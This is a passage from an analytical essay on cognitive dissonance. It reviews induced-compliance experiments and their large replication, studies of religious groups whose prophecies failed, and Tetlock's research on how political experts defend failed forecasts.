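In an induced-compliance experiment, an experimenter gets people to speak or write against their own opinion, varies how good a reason they have for doing it, and then asks what they think. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the classic version, run with 71 male students at Stanford.

Each student spent half an hour filling a tray with twelve spools, emptying it and filling it again. He spent another half-hour turning 48 square pegs, a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told him, falsely, that the study compared people who came with no expectations and people who had heard beforehand from a hired student that the tasks were fun.

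Students in the control group went straight to a final interview. The experimenter told the rest that the hired student had just cancelled, then, with a show of embarrassment, offered some of them one dollar and others twenty dollars to fill in and be on call in future. Those who agreed met a young woman in the next room and told her how enjoyable the tasks were. The woman, who was working for the experimenters, replied that a friend had called the experiment boring. Most of the students assured her that it was very interesting.

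The interviewer claimed to be collecting opinions for the psychology department and did not know how much each student had received. He asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The control group averaged −0.45, the twenty-dollar group −0.05 and the one-dollar group +1.35.

One might expect the better-paid students to feel warmer about the whole business. Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted the opposite, because they took the amount of dissonance to depend on a ratio:

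D / (D + C)

D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the person did, such as knowing that the pegs were dull. C is the total weight of the thoughts that fit with it, such as knowing that he had a good reason. As an invented example, suppose D is 4. If one dollar brings C to 1, the ratio D/(D + C) is 0.8, and if twenty dollars bring C to 12, it falls to 0.25. A student paid one dollar has a poor excuse for lying compared with one paid twenty, but he can ease the conflict by deciding that the pegs weren't so bad.

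Festinger and Carlsmith checked whether the one-dollar students had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. They had secretly taped the conversations, and two raters who didn't know how much each student was paid scored them for content and persuasiveness. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on every measure, so extra effort by the one-dollar students can't explain the result.

The groups were small, however. Festinger and Carlsmith analysed 20 students in each, after discarding 11 others, seven of them from the one-dollar group. Two of the 11 had told the woman the truth and three had refused to be hired. People who won't lie about a dull task are probably the least likely to change their minds about it, so leaving them out can make a group's opinions look easier to change than they were.

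### The replication in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied participants' freedom to choose instead of their payment. They told some participants to write an essay against their own opinion, and asked others to write one while reminding them that they could refuse. People who could have refused have no outside excuse for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes how researchers came to see choice as necessary for the effect and as the way to distinguish dissonance from rival explanations.

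Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and 14 languages. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found an effect with a Cohen's d of 2.40. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Vaidis and his colleagues registered their main analyses before collecting data. They kept people who refused or disobeyed the essay instructions in those analyses, to avoid the bias that comes from dropping them.

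In nearly all the laboratories, students gave their opinion of a tuition increase or another unpopular policy in a survey at least a week before the experiment. When they came in, they read that a university committee was considering the policy. The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups. Two groups wrote arguments for the policy, and the third suggested other topics for the committee to look into. The experimenters told students in the two high-choice groups that taking part was entirely up to them, and these students agreed aloud and signed a form. The low-choice group was simply told to begin.

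| Condition | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay against own view, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Essay against own view, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

After exclusions, the comparison of final attitudes included 3,822 students and the comparison of attitude changes included 2,724. Free choice made no detectable difference to either. The effect was −0.03 for final attitudes (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) and 0.02 for attitude changes (−0.07 to 0.11). An earlier pooled analysis of induced-compliance studies had estimated the effect at 0.81, far above both intervals.

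Writing against their own view made the high-choice students more favourable to higher fees than the neutral group (d = 0.26), and they had moved further since the survey (d = 0.31). But they still didn't support higher fees, averaging 2.60 on a scale where 9 is strong agreement. They had shifted by one point, and students who had not argued for higher fees shifted about half as much.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that this second result "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. The support is weak, though, because anyone who spends five minutes thinking up reasons for higher fees may find one or two of them persuasive without any inner conflict. The comparison between high and low choice avoids this problem, because both groups thought up the same sort of arguments and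 differed only in whether they had an excuse. According to the theory, that difference should matter, so the missing effect of choice is the more important finding.

A dissonance theorist can answer that inconsistency alone produces the discomfort and that choice was a later addition to the theory. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that their data could fit this version, which is closer to Festinger's 1957 proposal. Both groups who wrote against their own view reported being more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group. But within the high-choice group, the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy afterwards. If people changed their attitudes because they felt bad, one would expect the reverse, unless the change had already relieved the feeling by the time they reported it. A theorist who gives up choice also needs another way to rule out self-persuasion,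 the problem Festinger and Carlsmith had used their two payments to solve.

### Objections and the reply

The most serious criticism concerns the low-choice group, whose members rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale. The Harmon-Joneses argued that these students felt free enough to experience dissonance, so the experiment compared two groups that both had it. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) compared the rating with those in older studies. They agreed that it was higher than usual, but found nine studies whose low-choice groups gave even higher ratings. The researchers who ran those nine studies had all interpreted their results as supporting the theory.

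Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the replication data using how free each student reported feeling. Among students who wrote against their own view, only those who reported high freedom brought their attitudes into line with the essay. The theory predicts this result, but the groups being compared were no longer randomly assigned. Sleegers and colleagues replied that someone who strongly opposes higher fees may both resent the task and hold on to that view, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. They added that among the neutral writers, those who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which the theory doesn't explain.

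The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the pandemic, the length of the essays, or an unrelated warm-up task that made the topic seem less important might have hidden the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that if a short warm-up task can abolish the effect, the effect should rarely occur in ordinary life, where people have nearly always just been doing something else. In their later column, the Harmon-Joneses asked why anyone would copy the 1983 article when only one of its two experiments had found the predicted change. That is a fair question about which study to copy, but it does little to defend the older literature, in which the 1983 procedure was typical.

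The reply's strongest argument is that this literature is weak. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies that used essays and varied how much choice participants had. Excluding the replication itself, the studies averaged fewer than 17 people per condition, the largest had 70, and none had a plan registered in advance. A researcher needs about 86 people per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Because studies this small still reported success nearly every time, many failures probably went unpublished.

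Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the theory, because they tested only one of several methods. Buttlar and colleagues, who include Vaidis, recommend looking at research on people who care about animals but eat meat, where a registered replication has been more successful. The Harmon-Joneses cite a more surprising study, in which the language model GPT-4o shifted its stated attitudes to match an essay it had written, and shifted them more when given a choice. They suggest this may be the best proof that humans do the same, since the model learned from humans. But its training data probably also included many descriptions of dissonance experiments.

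Thomas Kelly, who made the archival case against the Chicago book, looks outside the laboratory in *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*. He cites studies of military conscription and of hazing, the ordeals that American student fraternities impose on new members. Neither conscripts nor new members came to justify what they had gone through in the way he thinks induced compliance predicts. The conscription evidence does little damage to a theory built on free choice, which would predict little change in people who were forced to serve. It counts more against the version in which inconsistency alone is enough to cause change. Hazing is a better test, since students choose to join fraternities and can leave. Kelly reports that harsher hazing does not predict greater solidarity.

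### Believers shown contrary evidence

None of these students had a belief that organized their lives. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson came closer to a failed prophecy in a 1975 study of about fifty high-school students from a church youth programme. The students declared publicly whether they believed that Jesus was the Son of God, then read a made-up news report of discoveries that discredited the New Testament. Batson measured their belief before and after they read it. The believers who accepted the report as true became more convinced that Jesus was divine, while those who dismissed it did not. Batson concluded that confronting committed believers with the facts may be useless, since they will either reject the facts or accept them and believe more strongly.

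The study met several of the 1956 conditions: conviction, a public commitment, evidence that some believers accepted, and fellow believers in the room. But the finding depends on the believers among the fifty participants who accepted the report. Batson could not assign people to accept it, so those who did may have been more doubtful from the start. If some of them had rated their faith unusually low the first time, their second rating would tend to rise whatever they had read. The report was also a written claim that they could check later, whereas the Chicago group saw for themselves that the predicted flood had not come.

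Researchers studying politics tested the idea on a much larger scale. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler described what became known as the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. In one of their experiments, conservatives who read that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to say that it had. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported that they had tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. People's beliefs generally became more accurate, even when the facts embarrassed their own side.

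The four researchers later worked together to study corrections of Donald Trump's claims. His supporters accepted the corrections to a fair degree and liked him as much as before. The Chicago leaders similarly gave up the flood date but kept believing in the spacemen. This suggests that believers don't usually deny plain facts and are more likely to stay loyal despite them.

### From an hour to several years

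Unlike observers of a sect, experimenters can assign people at random, which lets them separate the effect of a commitment from the character of the people who make it. Charles Laughead sacrificed his job for his belief in flying saucers and went on believing, but someone willing to do that may have been unusually hard to discourage from the start.

Laboratory experiments can't ethically reproduce the commitment of someone in a movement. A student who has defended higher fees for five minutes has lost nothing and will probably never have to explain the essay to anyone. Someone who has spent ten years in a movement may have found a career, a spouse and most of their friends through it. Dissonance might grow with each of those, in which case laboratory effects are far too small to indicate what happens in a group. Repeated disappointment might instead wear the belief down, which an experiment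 that ends within the hour would also miss. So the failure to find an effect of choice with tuition essays doesn't show whether Laughead felt dissonance when he said he couldn't afford to doubt, and a positive result wouldn't have shown it either.

The experiments also measured private opinions, such as ratings of a peg-turning task, tuition fees or the divinity of Jesus. Such ratings can't test the boldest prediction in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which was about recruiting. Testing it requires records of what groups did in the months and years after their predicted dates passed.

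## Other religious groups whose dates passed

Researchers have followed only a handful of religious groups past a failed date. None of the closest studies found ordinary members recruiting harder afterwards, which counts against the 1956 hypothesis. Scholars disagree much more about whether the groups survive. For decades most specialists held that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy, but Thomas Kelly, who made the archival case against the Chicago book, argues that they usually do not.

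### Forty-two days underground

In 1962 Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden published an early attempt to repeat the Chicago findings. They had studied a small church of American Pentecostals, Christians who believe God still gives people powers of prophecy and healing. The church's prophet, whom the researchers called "Mrs. Shepard", had given messages that seemed to foretell a nuclear war. Her followers believed that a third of humanity would die and that they would miraculously heal the sick survivors. They built fallout shelters linked by intercom, and about 135 of them went in on 4 July.

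The group Hardyck and Braden studied was probably the Full Gospel church of Benson, Arizona. Time reported that the church's members vanished on 4 July 1960, leaving their station wagons in the driveways. The Press' *Sect Members Hide From 'Prophesied' Nuclear Attack* (1960) describes how police kicked in a door, found a trapdoor in a bedroom closet, and met an annoyed Glenn Scott ten feet down with his family and about 15 others. Scott said they would come out if no attack had happened by Saturday. If this was the same church, most of its members stayed five weeks past that deadline, since 103 of the believers Hardyck and Braden studied remained underground for 42 days, until Mrs. Shepard told them to leave.

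According to the religious historian J. Gordon Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), the members met in their church a few hours after leaving the shelters. Mrs. Shepard asked, "Did you have victory?" and they answered in unison that they had. They then went back over her recorded messages and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They concluded that they had misread God, who had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world. They still thought that war was close, but they made no effort to win converts, although reporters were watching and they had plenty of chances.

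Hardyck and Braden did not find the recruiting that the 1956 hypothesis predicted, but their study fits its prediction that conviction would endure. Melton reports that the members said their faith had grown stronger, and the sociologists Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, also summarize the study as finding that belief stayed firm. Kelly is therefore misleading about the conviction in writing that Hardyck and Braden looked for "enduring conviction and proselytization" and did not find it.

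The half that fits rests on weak evidence. Hardyck and Braden did not watch the group and relied on interviews afterwards, and Balch and colleagues doubt that the members told the truth in those interviews. When Balch and colleagues did fieldwork with another sect, they often found that people's memories of a failed date didn't match what observers had seen at the time. The 32 people who came out early are also the most likely to have lost faith, and neither Balch nor Melton describes what they believed. It is also unclear whether the church met the condition that a prediction be specific enough to refute, since its members could reread the messages and find no prediction.

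Hardyck and Braden suggested two reasons why the church did not recruit. Outsiders had hardly mocked it, so its members had little need to justify themselves, and they gave one another so much support that they didn't need converts to reassure them. The second suggestion poses a problem for the original theory, which holds that believers need support from one another to start recruiting. If people give up their beliefs when they have too little support and feel no need for converts when they have too much, the hypothesis applies only to groups in between, and nobody has said how to recognize such a group beforehand.

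### A war due at 5:55 p.m.

Robert Balch and his colleagues studied a clearer case in Missoula, Montana. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor there, led a small sect that had broken away from the Baha'i Faith, a religion founded in nineteenth-century Persia. The Baha'i Faith had expelled Jensen in 1960 and disavows his sect. In 1969 a court convicted him of a sexual offence against a fifteen-year-old patient, and in prison he came to believe he was the returned Jesus. He used the Bible, Baha'i writings and pyramid lore to predict that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980.

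About a month before that date, Balch's team began joining the sect's meetings and work, with Jensen's permission. On the day, they waited in three of the shelters, and over the next six months they interviewed 41 of Jensen's followers. They judged that the sect met all five of the 1956 conditions. Jensen had written that a religion unable to name the day and hour of the holocaust "lacks Divine Guidance". Some believers had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him, and many ran up large bills building shelters. Roughly 150 people in four states planned to go underground. The sect had recruited openly for years, unlike the Chicago group as the psychologists described it. Members taught less in the last two months because they were busy with the shelters.

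In the community shelter, nobody remarked on it when 5:55 passed. People began slipping out through the unfinished door. At about 8:30 a large group, including Balch, went to a restaurant, where they ate mostly in silence and never mentioned the bombs.

Jensen moved his predicted date for the war to 7 May, then to 22 or 23 May. He also claimed to have fulfilled the prophecy in the Book of Revelation that an angel would pour a bowl into the air, because reporters had telephoned from as far away as Australia. His followers preferred another of his explanations, that Noah had also been wrong the first time he predicted the flood. Few of them believed the new dates, and Jensen later admitted to the researchers that he had been "grasping at straws".

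On 16 May he did call for recruits, telling his followers that the war would wait until they had gathered the 144,000 people mentioned in Revelation. He brought a box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took any. Members hardly taught at all that summer, and most avoided mentioning the faith unless somebody asked. About 80 people had come to the feast on the eve of the war, but 36 came on 16 May and 11 on 27 September.

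The attendance figures overstate the loss of faith, because some of the 80 were friends and relatives who had never known much about Jensen. After six months, Balch's team could find only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in him, though three of them had been central to the group. The loss of faith was much greater outside Montana. All the believers in Arkansas gave up, as did most in Colorado and Wyoming, although the researchers had only eight interviews from those states and did not trust their exact numbers.

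*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997), a later paper from the same research, reports instead that nobody defected for six months and that those who left usually blamed quarrels over doctrine or personalities. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of most out-of-state followers by the end of the summer. The earlier account seems more reliable because Balch and his colleagues wrote it closer to the events and described each state separately.

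Balch's team pointed to the first hours after the prophecy failed to explain why these believers lost heart when the other two groups had proclaimed a victory. Dorothy Martin's followers were in one house when the flood failed to come. She gave them an explanation before dawn, and they soon faced reporters together. The shelter church had its intercom and held a news conference. Jensen's people were scattered across four states with no plan for keeping in touch, and the Missoula members did not meet as a group for more than two weeks. People who have to defend a belief in front of a sceptical audience are likely to act like believers whatever they feel, which commits them to it again.

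This could explain the burst of publicity in Chicago without assuming much inner conflict. But Balch and his colleagues arrived at the explanation after they knew the results, as Hardyck and Braden had with theirs. Together, the two teams propose that recruiting depends on ridicule, mutual support, how important the prediction is to members' identity, how quickly the leader responds, and contact with reporters. Three groups are too few to tell which of these five factors mattered.

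### Twenty dates in fifteen years

Jensen's sect carried on, and between 1979 and 1995 he and his deputy, Neal Chase, announced twenty dates. Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would fall into orbit around the Earth in 1986 and break up. Chase made all eighteen predictions in the 1990s, most of them about terrorists destroying New York with a nuclear bomb. Balch and colleagues kept returning to the group through these years, so their work is the best record of how repeated failed predictions affect believers.

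The two leaders behaved much as the 1956 hypothesis says they should. After each date they sent out press releases, some as far as the Vatican, and urged everyone to recruit. They also had an explanation ready each time, and Balch's team counted seven kinds:

- The event had happened spiritually. Jensen said that a "spiritual stone" had hit the Earth in place of the comet.
- It had happened physically, but in an unexpected form, such as the worldwide press coverage of 1980.
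- They had miscalculated the date.
- They had made a prediction, which can be wrong, and not a prophecy, which comes from God.
- They had a duty to warn people even when they weren't sure.
- God had granted a reprieve.
- God had been testing the believers.

Chase presented miscalculations as successes. He had said that a bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. When terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with an ordinary bomb three months later, he cited a verse in the Book of Daniel about lives prolonged "for a season and a time", interpreted a season as three months, and announced that he had been right to the second. In October 1994, after several more failures, he claimed a "100 percent track record".

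Ordinary members reacted differently. They built no shelters before the comet was due, and some were already repeating the excuses from 1980, that Jensen was only a man and might be mistaken, or that this could be another test. The morning after the predicted date, they went to work as usual. By the 1990s one of Jensen's staunchest supporters was telling possible recruits to ignore Chase's dates, and a former officer of the sect's governing council said that people had been "desensitized" and would be shocked if a prediction came true. Members kept recruiting but talked more about Jensen's mission than about the war. They spent more and more time on choir practice, a television show and committee meetings run by Robert's Rules of Order.

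Each failed date affected members less than the last because they had stopped risking anything on the predictions. By the standards of the 1956 book, they no longer had the conviction or commitment that would produce dissonance. Balch's team criticize the theory for treating prophets and followers alike and for ignoring repeated failure. Both criticisms seem fair, but the evidence about leaders comes from only two men in this sect. People who enjoy issuing press releases may be more likely to become prophets, in which case Jensen and Chase's energy after each failure reflects their temperament.

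### Five dollars now or five hundred later

After April 1980, several people who had seemed certain of the war told Balch's team that they had always been sceptical. They may have hidden their doubts before the date or misremembered their beliefs after it. In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), the economists Augenblick, Cunha and two colleagues describe a way to measure conviction before a predicted date.

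Harold Camping, the president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, had announced that God would take the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars promoting the date, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. The economists reasoned that anyone who believed Camping would place no value on money received after 21 May, because the saved would be in heaven and the rest would have nothing to buy.

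In the weeks before the date, they offered Family Radio members a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. They made the same offer to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. The Adventists served as a comparison group because they also expect Christ to return soon but attached no importance to 21 May.

The economists used a standard procedure that gives participants a reason to answer truthfully. Each participant names the smallest later payment they would accept instead of the $5, and a random draw then sets the payment on offer. If the draw is at least as large as the stated minimum, the participant waits and receives the drawn amount. Otherwise, they take the $5. Someone who would accept $20 gains nothing by asking for $100, because a draw of $50 would then leave them with only $5.

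Nearly all the Family Radio members preferred $5 now to any later amount, including $500. The Adventists asked for a premium for waiting similar to what people ask for in laboratory studies of patience. Ordinary impatience aside, a person interested only in money should wait for $500 if the chance of being able to spend it is more than 1 percent, because 0.01 × $500 = $5. Taken at face value, these choices imply that the Family Radio members thought the chance that Camping was wrong was tiny.

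Their choices may slightly exaggerate that certainty. Five dollars is a small sum, and a believer might refuse $500 because accepting it would feel disloyal to God. Participants chose in private, so they were not showing off to other believers, but they could still have felt disloyal. The economists also varied the chance that the choice would count, so that some participants could expect more money from disbelief than others, and found no significant difference between the groups. They conclude that the members had chosen to believe and were not relying on evidence. That goes too far, because a person convinced by Camping's biblical arithmetic would also ignore the money, just as most people would not change their view of the date of Christmas for $500.

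The experiment ended before 21 May, so it did not measure how belief changed after the date passed. The Journalist's Resource describes the uneventful day as devastating for followers, many of whom had sold their possessions. Camping moved the end of the world to 21 October, and that date passed too. The economists did establish that people in such a group can be entirely sincere, which the Chicago researchers could only infer from what members said and what they gave up.

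### The Millerites and the Jehovah's Witnesses

The largest failure happened in the United States in the 1840s. William Miller, a student of the Bible, calculated that Christ would return around 1843, then revised the date more than once, finally to 22 October 1844. He had an estimated 50,000 followers. When Christ did not come, Miller wrote, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment." According to Melton, few of the others went so far, and most continued to expect Christ soon.

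Hiram Edson, who led the believers in Port Gibson, New York, had waited with them in his barn until midnight. Some went home at dawn. The rest prayed, talked about their confusion, and persuaded one another that God would show them their mistake. On his way to comfort other disappointed believers nearby, Edson thought of an explanation. Miller had pictured Christ as a high priest stepping out of a temple in heaven to return to Earth. Edson decided that Christ had instead entered the innermost room of that temple on 22 October, and still had work to do there. In his view, Miller's date was correct, but the event had taken place where nobody could see it. The people who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists.

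Festinger and his colleagues wrote that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton objected that it has several million members today, and Augenblick and colleagues put the Adventist church's worldwide membership at 16.3 million around 2011. Almost all of those members come from families that never waited for Christ in 1844, and their church teaches that nobody can know the date of his return. The size of the modern church shows that Edson's version of the faith could attract new people, but it is poor evidence of how the original 50,000 coped. Some of them tried again with new dates, such as 1854, and fewer believers accepted each successive date, as happened later in Missoula.

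The Jehovah's Witnesses grew out of a movement led by Charles Taze Russell, who expected God to complete his earthly kingdom in 1914 (Religion News Service, *When Trumpian prophecy fails*, 2020). The Witnesses now teach that Christ began to rule in 1914, invisibly and in heaven, which is close to how Edson reinterpreted 1844. They later calculated in their publications that the first 6,000 years of human history would end in 1975, and many Witnesses expected the final battle then.

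The Witnesses are a good group for testing the claim about recruiting, because every member has a duty to preach to strangers and the organization has long kept count of this preaching. The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt wrote in 1970 about the movement's earlier dates, and another sociologist, Richard Singelenberg, examined the effect of 1975 on Dutch Witnesses in a 1989 article. As Kelly summarizes them, both found that recruiting suffered after a failed prediction. People sometimes cite the two articles together, but Zygmunt's was published too early to be evidence about 1975. The movement survived all these dates while recruiting less, the reverse of what Festinger's team predicted.

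### How believers save a prophecy

Melton thought the psychologists had misunderstood what holds such groups together. They had written that a millennial movement is typically organized around a prediction. Melton saw the prediction as one belief among many, and members also have friends, rituals and beliefs about the universe that a missed date can't disprove. Outsiders who know only the date see a plain failure, but members have many reasons to stay and can usually interpret the prophecy so that it came true.

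Zygmunt had already listed three responses in 1972: believers can admit an error of dating, blame some person or force for the delay, or claim that the prophecy came true at least in part. Melton argued that believers usually settle on the last of these in the long run, and that they do so by "spiritualizing" the prediction, as Edson did. They replace an event that everybody could have seen with one that only the faithful can perceive. Meanwhile they repair the group by gathering, singing, encouraging one another and looking to their leader, which Melton calls reaffirmation. Edson visited fellow believers that morning and did not try to preach to the public.

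One of Melton's examples is Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who announced in 1814, at 64, that she would give birth to a holy child named Shiloh. Several doctors confirmed the pregnancy. No child came, the symptoms faded, and she died within weeks. Her follower George Turner explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven. This explanation lasted because nobody could check it, but Turner then predicted that the boy would return in 1820. When followers could see that this prediction had failed, most turned to a rival, John Wroe, who said that Shiloh would return after a period of testing with no fixed end.

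The Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups, shows how much a prediction can change after its date passes. Its members expected a visible event involving atomic energy by Christmas morning 1967. When nothing happened, they did not noticeably increase their recruiting efforts. A year later Nellie Cain, a member of a Michigan group, was writing that "a great Cosmic release" of vibrations had been under way all along.

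Lorne Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, brought together the studies published over the previous thirty years. He sorted groups' responses into recruiting, explaining the failure away, and reaffirming their common life. In his account, groups survive best when members support one another, a leader explains the failure quickly, the prediction was vague, and the group's beliefs are broad enough to absorb the failure. Balch's fieldwork supports some of this. Jensen was slow to explain the failure and his followers were demoralized, but those in Missoula could draw on more than a century of Baha'i teaching, and they talked less about the bombs and more about living by Baha'i principles.

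However, Melton's claim that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails" is too strong. It is true of the explanations that groups eventually settle on, but not of what many members experienced. Miller said he had been wrong. Some of Jensen's followers took months to admit to the researchers how badly the quiet evening of 29 April had shaken them, and others left. A historian who reads what the remaining members wrote years later will mostly find accounts by people who were satisfied with the explanation.

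### Whether failure kills the group

In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) starts from the argument that research on failed prophecy suffers from survivorship bias, because it relies on groups that lasted, while those that vanished left little to study. The Adventists have archives, historians and millions of members. A sect of thirty people that broke up in a week has none of these, and nobody will ever count it unless a reporter happened to be there.

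Kelly also argues that the published cases don't support the usual conclusion even if one ignores the missing ones. He rechecked the groups that Melton and Dawson had cited as survivors. In his article on the Chicago study, he reports that two of Melton's five broke up immediately, one lost a great many members, and nobody can establish what happened to another. (Melton says he gave four examples, so Kelly is evidently counting Martin's group as well.) Dawson had listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although it was already defunct according to his source. In Kelly's count, the most common outcome after a failed prophecy is that the group ends.

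These corrections seriously weaken the older consensus. A reviewer who lists Martin's group as a survivor is counting one that was gone within weeks. But Kelly's figures depend on whether the group, its general outlook or its particular prediction has to survive, since one can survive when another does not.

| Case | The prediction | The wider worldview | The group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostal shelter church | Members decided they had misread it | Kept, including the belief that war was near | Intact in the weeks afterwards |
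| Jensen's sect, 1980 | New dates within days, which few believed | Kept by most in Missoula, lost by most elsewhere | Smaller, with fewer than 90 members in 1994 |
| Millerites, 1844 | Abandoned by Miller, moved to heaven by Edson | Kept by most | Split, with some branches still growing |
| Jehovah's Witnesses, 1914 | Moved to heaven | Kept | Survived and grew |

Every group in the table revised or gave up its original prediction. If that counts as a group's failure, a failed prophecy is fatal almost by definition. The worldview survived much more often, at least among believers who stayed in touch with one another. Some groups survived and others didn't, but the count depends on how survival is defined. Jensen's sect lost nearly all its followers in three states but was still holding weekly meetings fifteen years later, so one scholar could record severe attrition and another survival.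 Stone (2009) complains in *Prophecy and Dissonance* that scholars in the older debate similarly reduced the whole 1956 study to whether believers recruit.

One way to avoid survivorship bias is to look only at groups that researchers or reporters noticed before the outcome was known. That leaves the Chicago group, which dissolved; the shelter church, which held together for as long as anyone followed it; and Jensen's sect, which shrank but continued. Three cases with different outcomes don't show whether groups usually survive a failed prediction. These groups also attracted newspaper coverage, which may make them unusual.

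Kelly's title also makes a causal claim, which he would need a comparison to support. Small new religious groups, like the flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s, often collapse for ordinary reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of such groups that never set a date disappear within five years. If 60 percent of those with a failed prophecy did too, the failure would have made no difference, even though most of the groups had died. Nobody seems to have worked out the real figure for similar groups that never set a date.

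His most useful suggestion is that groups do better when they take their dates from an authority that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when they rely on a leader's private revelations or claim to be divine. This is because followers can then reject the prediction without rejecting the authority behind it. Edson could lose faith in Miller's arithmetic and still believe the Book of Hebrews, but someone who stopped trusting Martin's messages had no other way of hearing from her spacemen.

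The known cases only partly support this. Southcott claimed private revelations and a miraculous pregnancy, and groups descended from her followers were apparently still waiting for Shiloh when Melton wrote in 1985, 171 years later. Jensen is hard to classify, because he said an angel had visited him in prison but defended his dates with scripture. Camping relied on the Bible alone, and his followers were devastated anyway. Size may also explain part of the pattern. A preacher who argues from the Bible can draw on millions of people who already revere it, so biblical movements tend to be larger before their dates arrive. A movement of 50,000 can lose 90% of its members and still have 5,000, but the same loss would have reduced Jensen's following to about fifteen.

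## How to tell a revised forecast from an excuse

Leland Jensen and his deputy told their followers that they had miscalculated a date, or that they had a duty to warn people even when they weren't sure. Political scientists and government advisers make similar excuses when their forecasts fail. But moving a date can also be the correct response to evidence. If a forecaster expected AGI in 2029 and now expects it in 2030, the new date alone doesn't show whether she is protecting a belief or has correctly updated her estimate.

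### Experts who got politics wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying this subject after watching American political advisers rationalize their mistakes about the Soviet Union. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes liberals who had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives who had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side seemed to learn from what happened. Tetlock therefore spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts that he could score, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

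Tetlock signed up 284 experts, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, and Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) counts 82,361 forecasts. Collins describes the procedure in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book. Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged twelve years in their field. Each question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock then checked whether events the experts considered 10 percent likely happened about 10 percent of the time, and whether the experts gave high probabilities to the things that happened and low ones to the things that didn't.

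The experts Philip Tetlock studied were badly overconfident. Events they were 90 percent sure of happened about 70 percent of the time, he says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Their forecasts were only slightly better than equal odds on each of three outcomes, and worse than a simple rule that the recent past will continue. But they did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that people who cite the book tend to leave out.

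The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand ideas. Foxes forecast better and changed their minds more when events surprised them.

To measure this, Tetlock compared the change in an expert's confidence with the change that probability theory requires. Take an invented expert who is 80 percent sure of her view of a country. She thinks a coup has a 20 percent chance if her view is right and a 60 percent chance if her rivals are right. When the coup happens, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new confidence in her own view:

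0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57 percent

She should lower her forecast by 23 points. Collins reports that foxes moved about 59 percent of the required amount and hedgehogs only 19 percent. In this example, a typical fox would end at about 67 percent and a typical hedgehog at about 76 percent.

In some exercises, the hedgehogs became more confident in a view that had just done badly. Of Tetlock's results, this is the closest to the fervour that Festinger and his colleagues expected in 1956. The more common failing was to revise in the right direction but by too little.

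### Seven ways to keep a view

Tetlock listed seven arguments that experts used to keep a view after a failed prediction, and called them belief-system defences. An invented expert can illustrate all of them. In 1990 she gives an 80 percent chance that Quebec will leave Canada by 2000. Quebec votes on the question in 1995, and 50.6 percent choose to stay. She could then argue any of the following:

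1. The conditions for her forecast never came about. She had meant that Quebec would leave if the federal government refused all concessions, and it made some.
2. An outside shock intervened, such as a recession that frightened voters.
3. She was almost right, since fewer than 30,000 people changing their votes would have reversed the result.
4. Only the timing was off, and Quebec will leave eventually.
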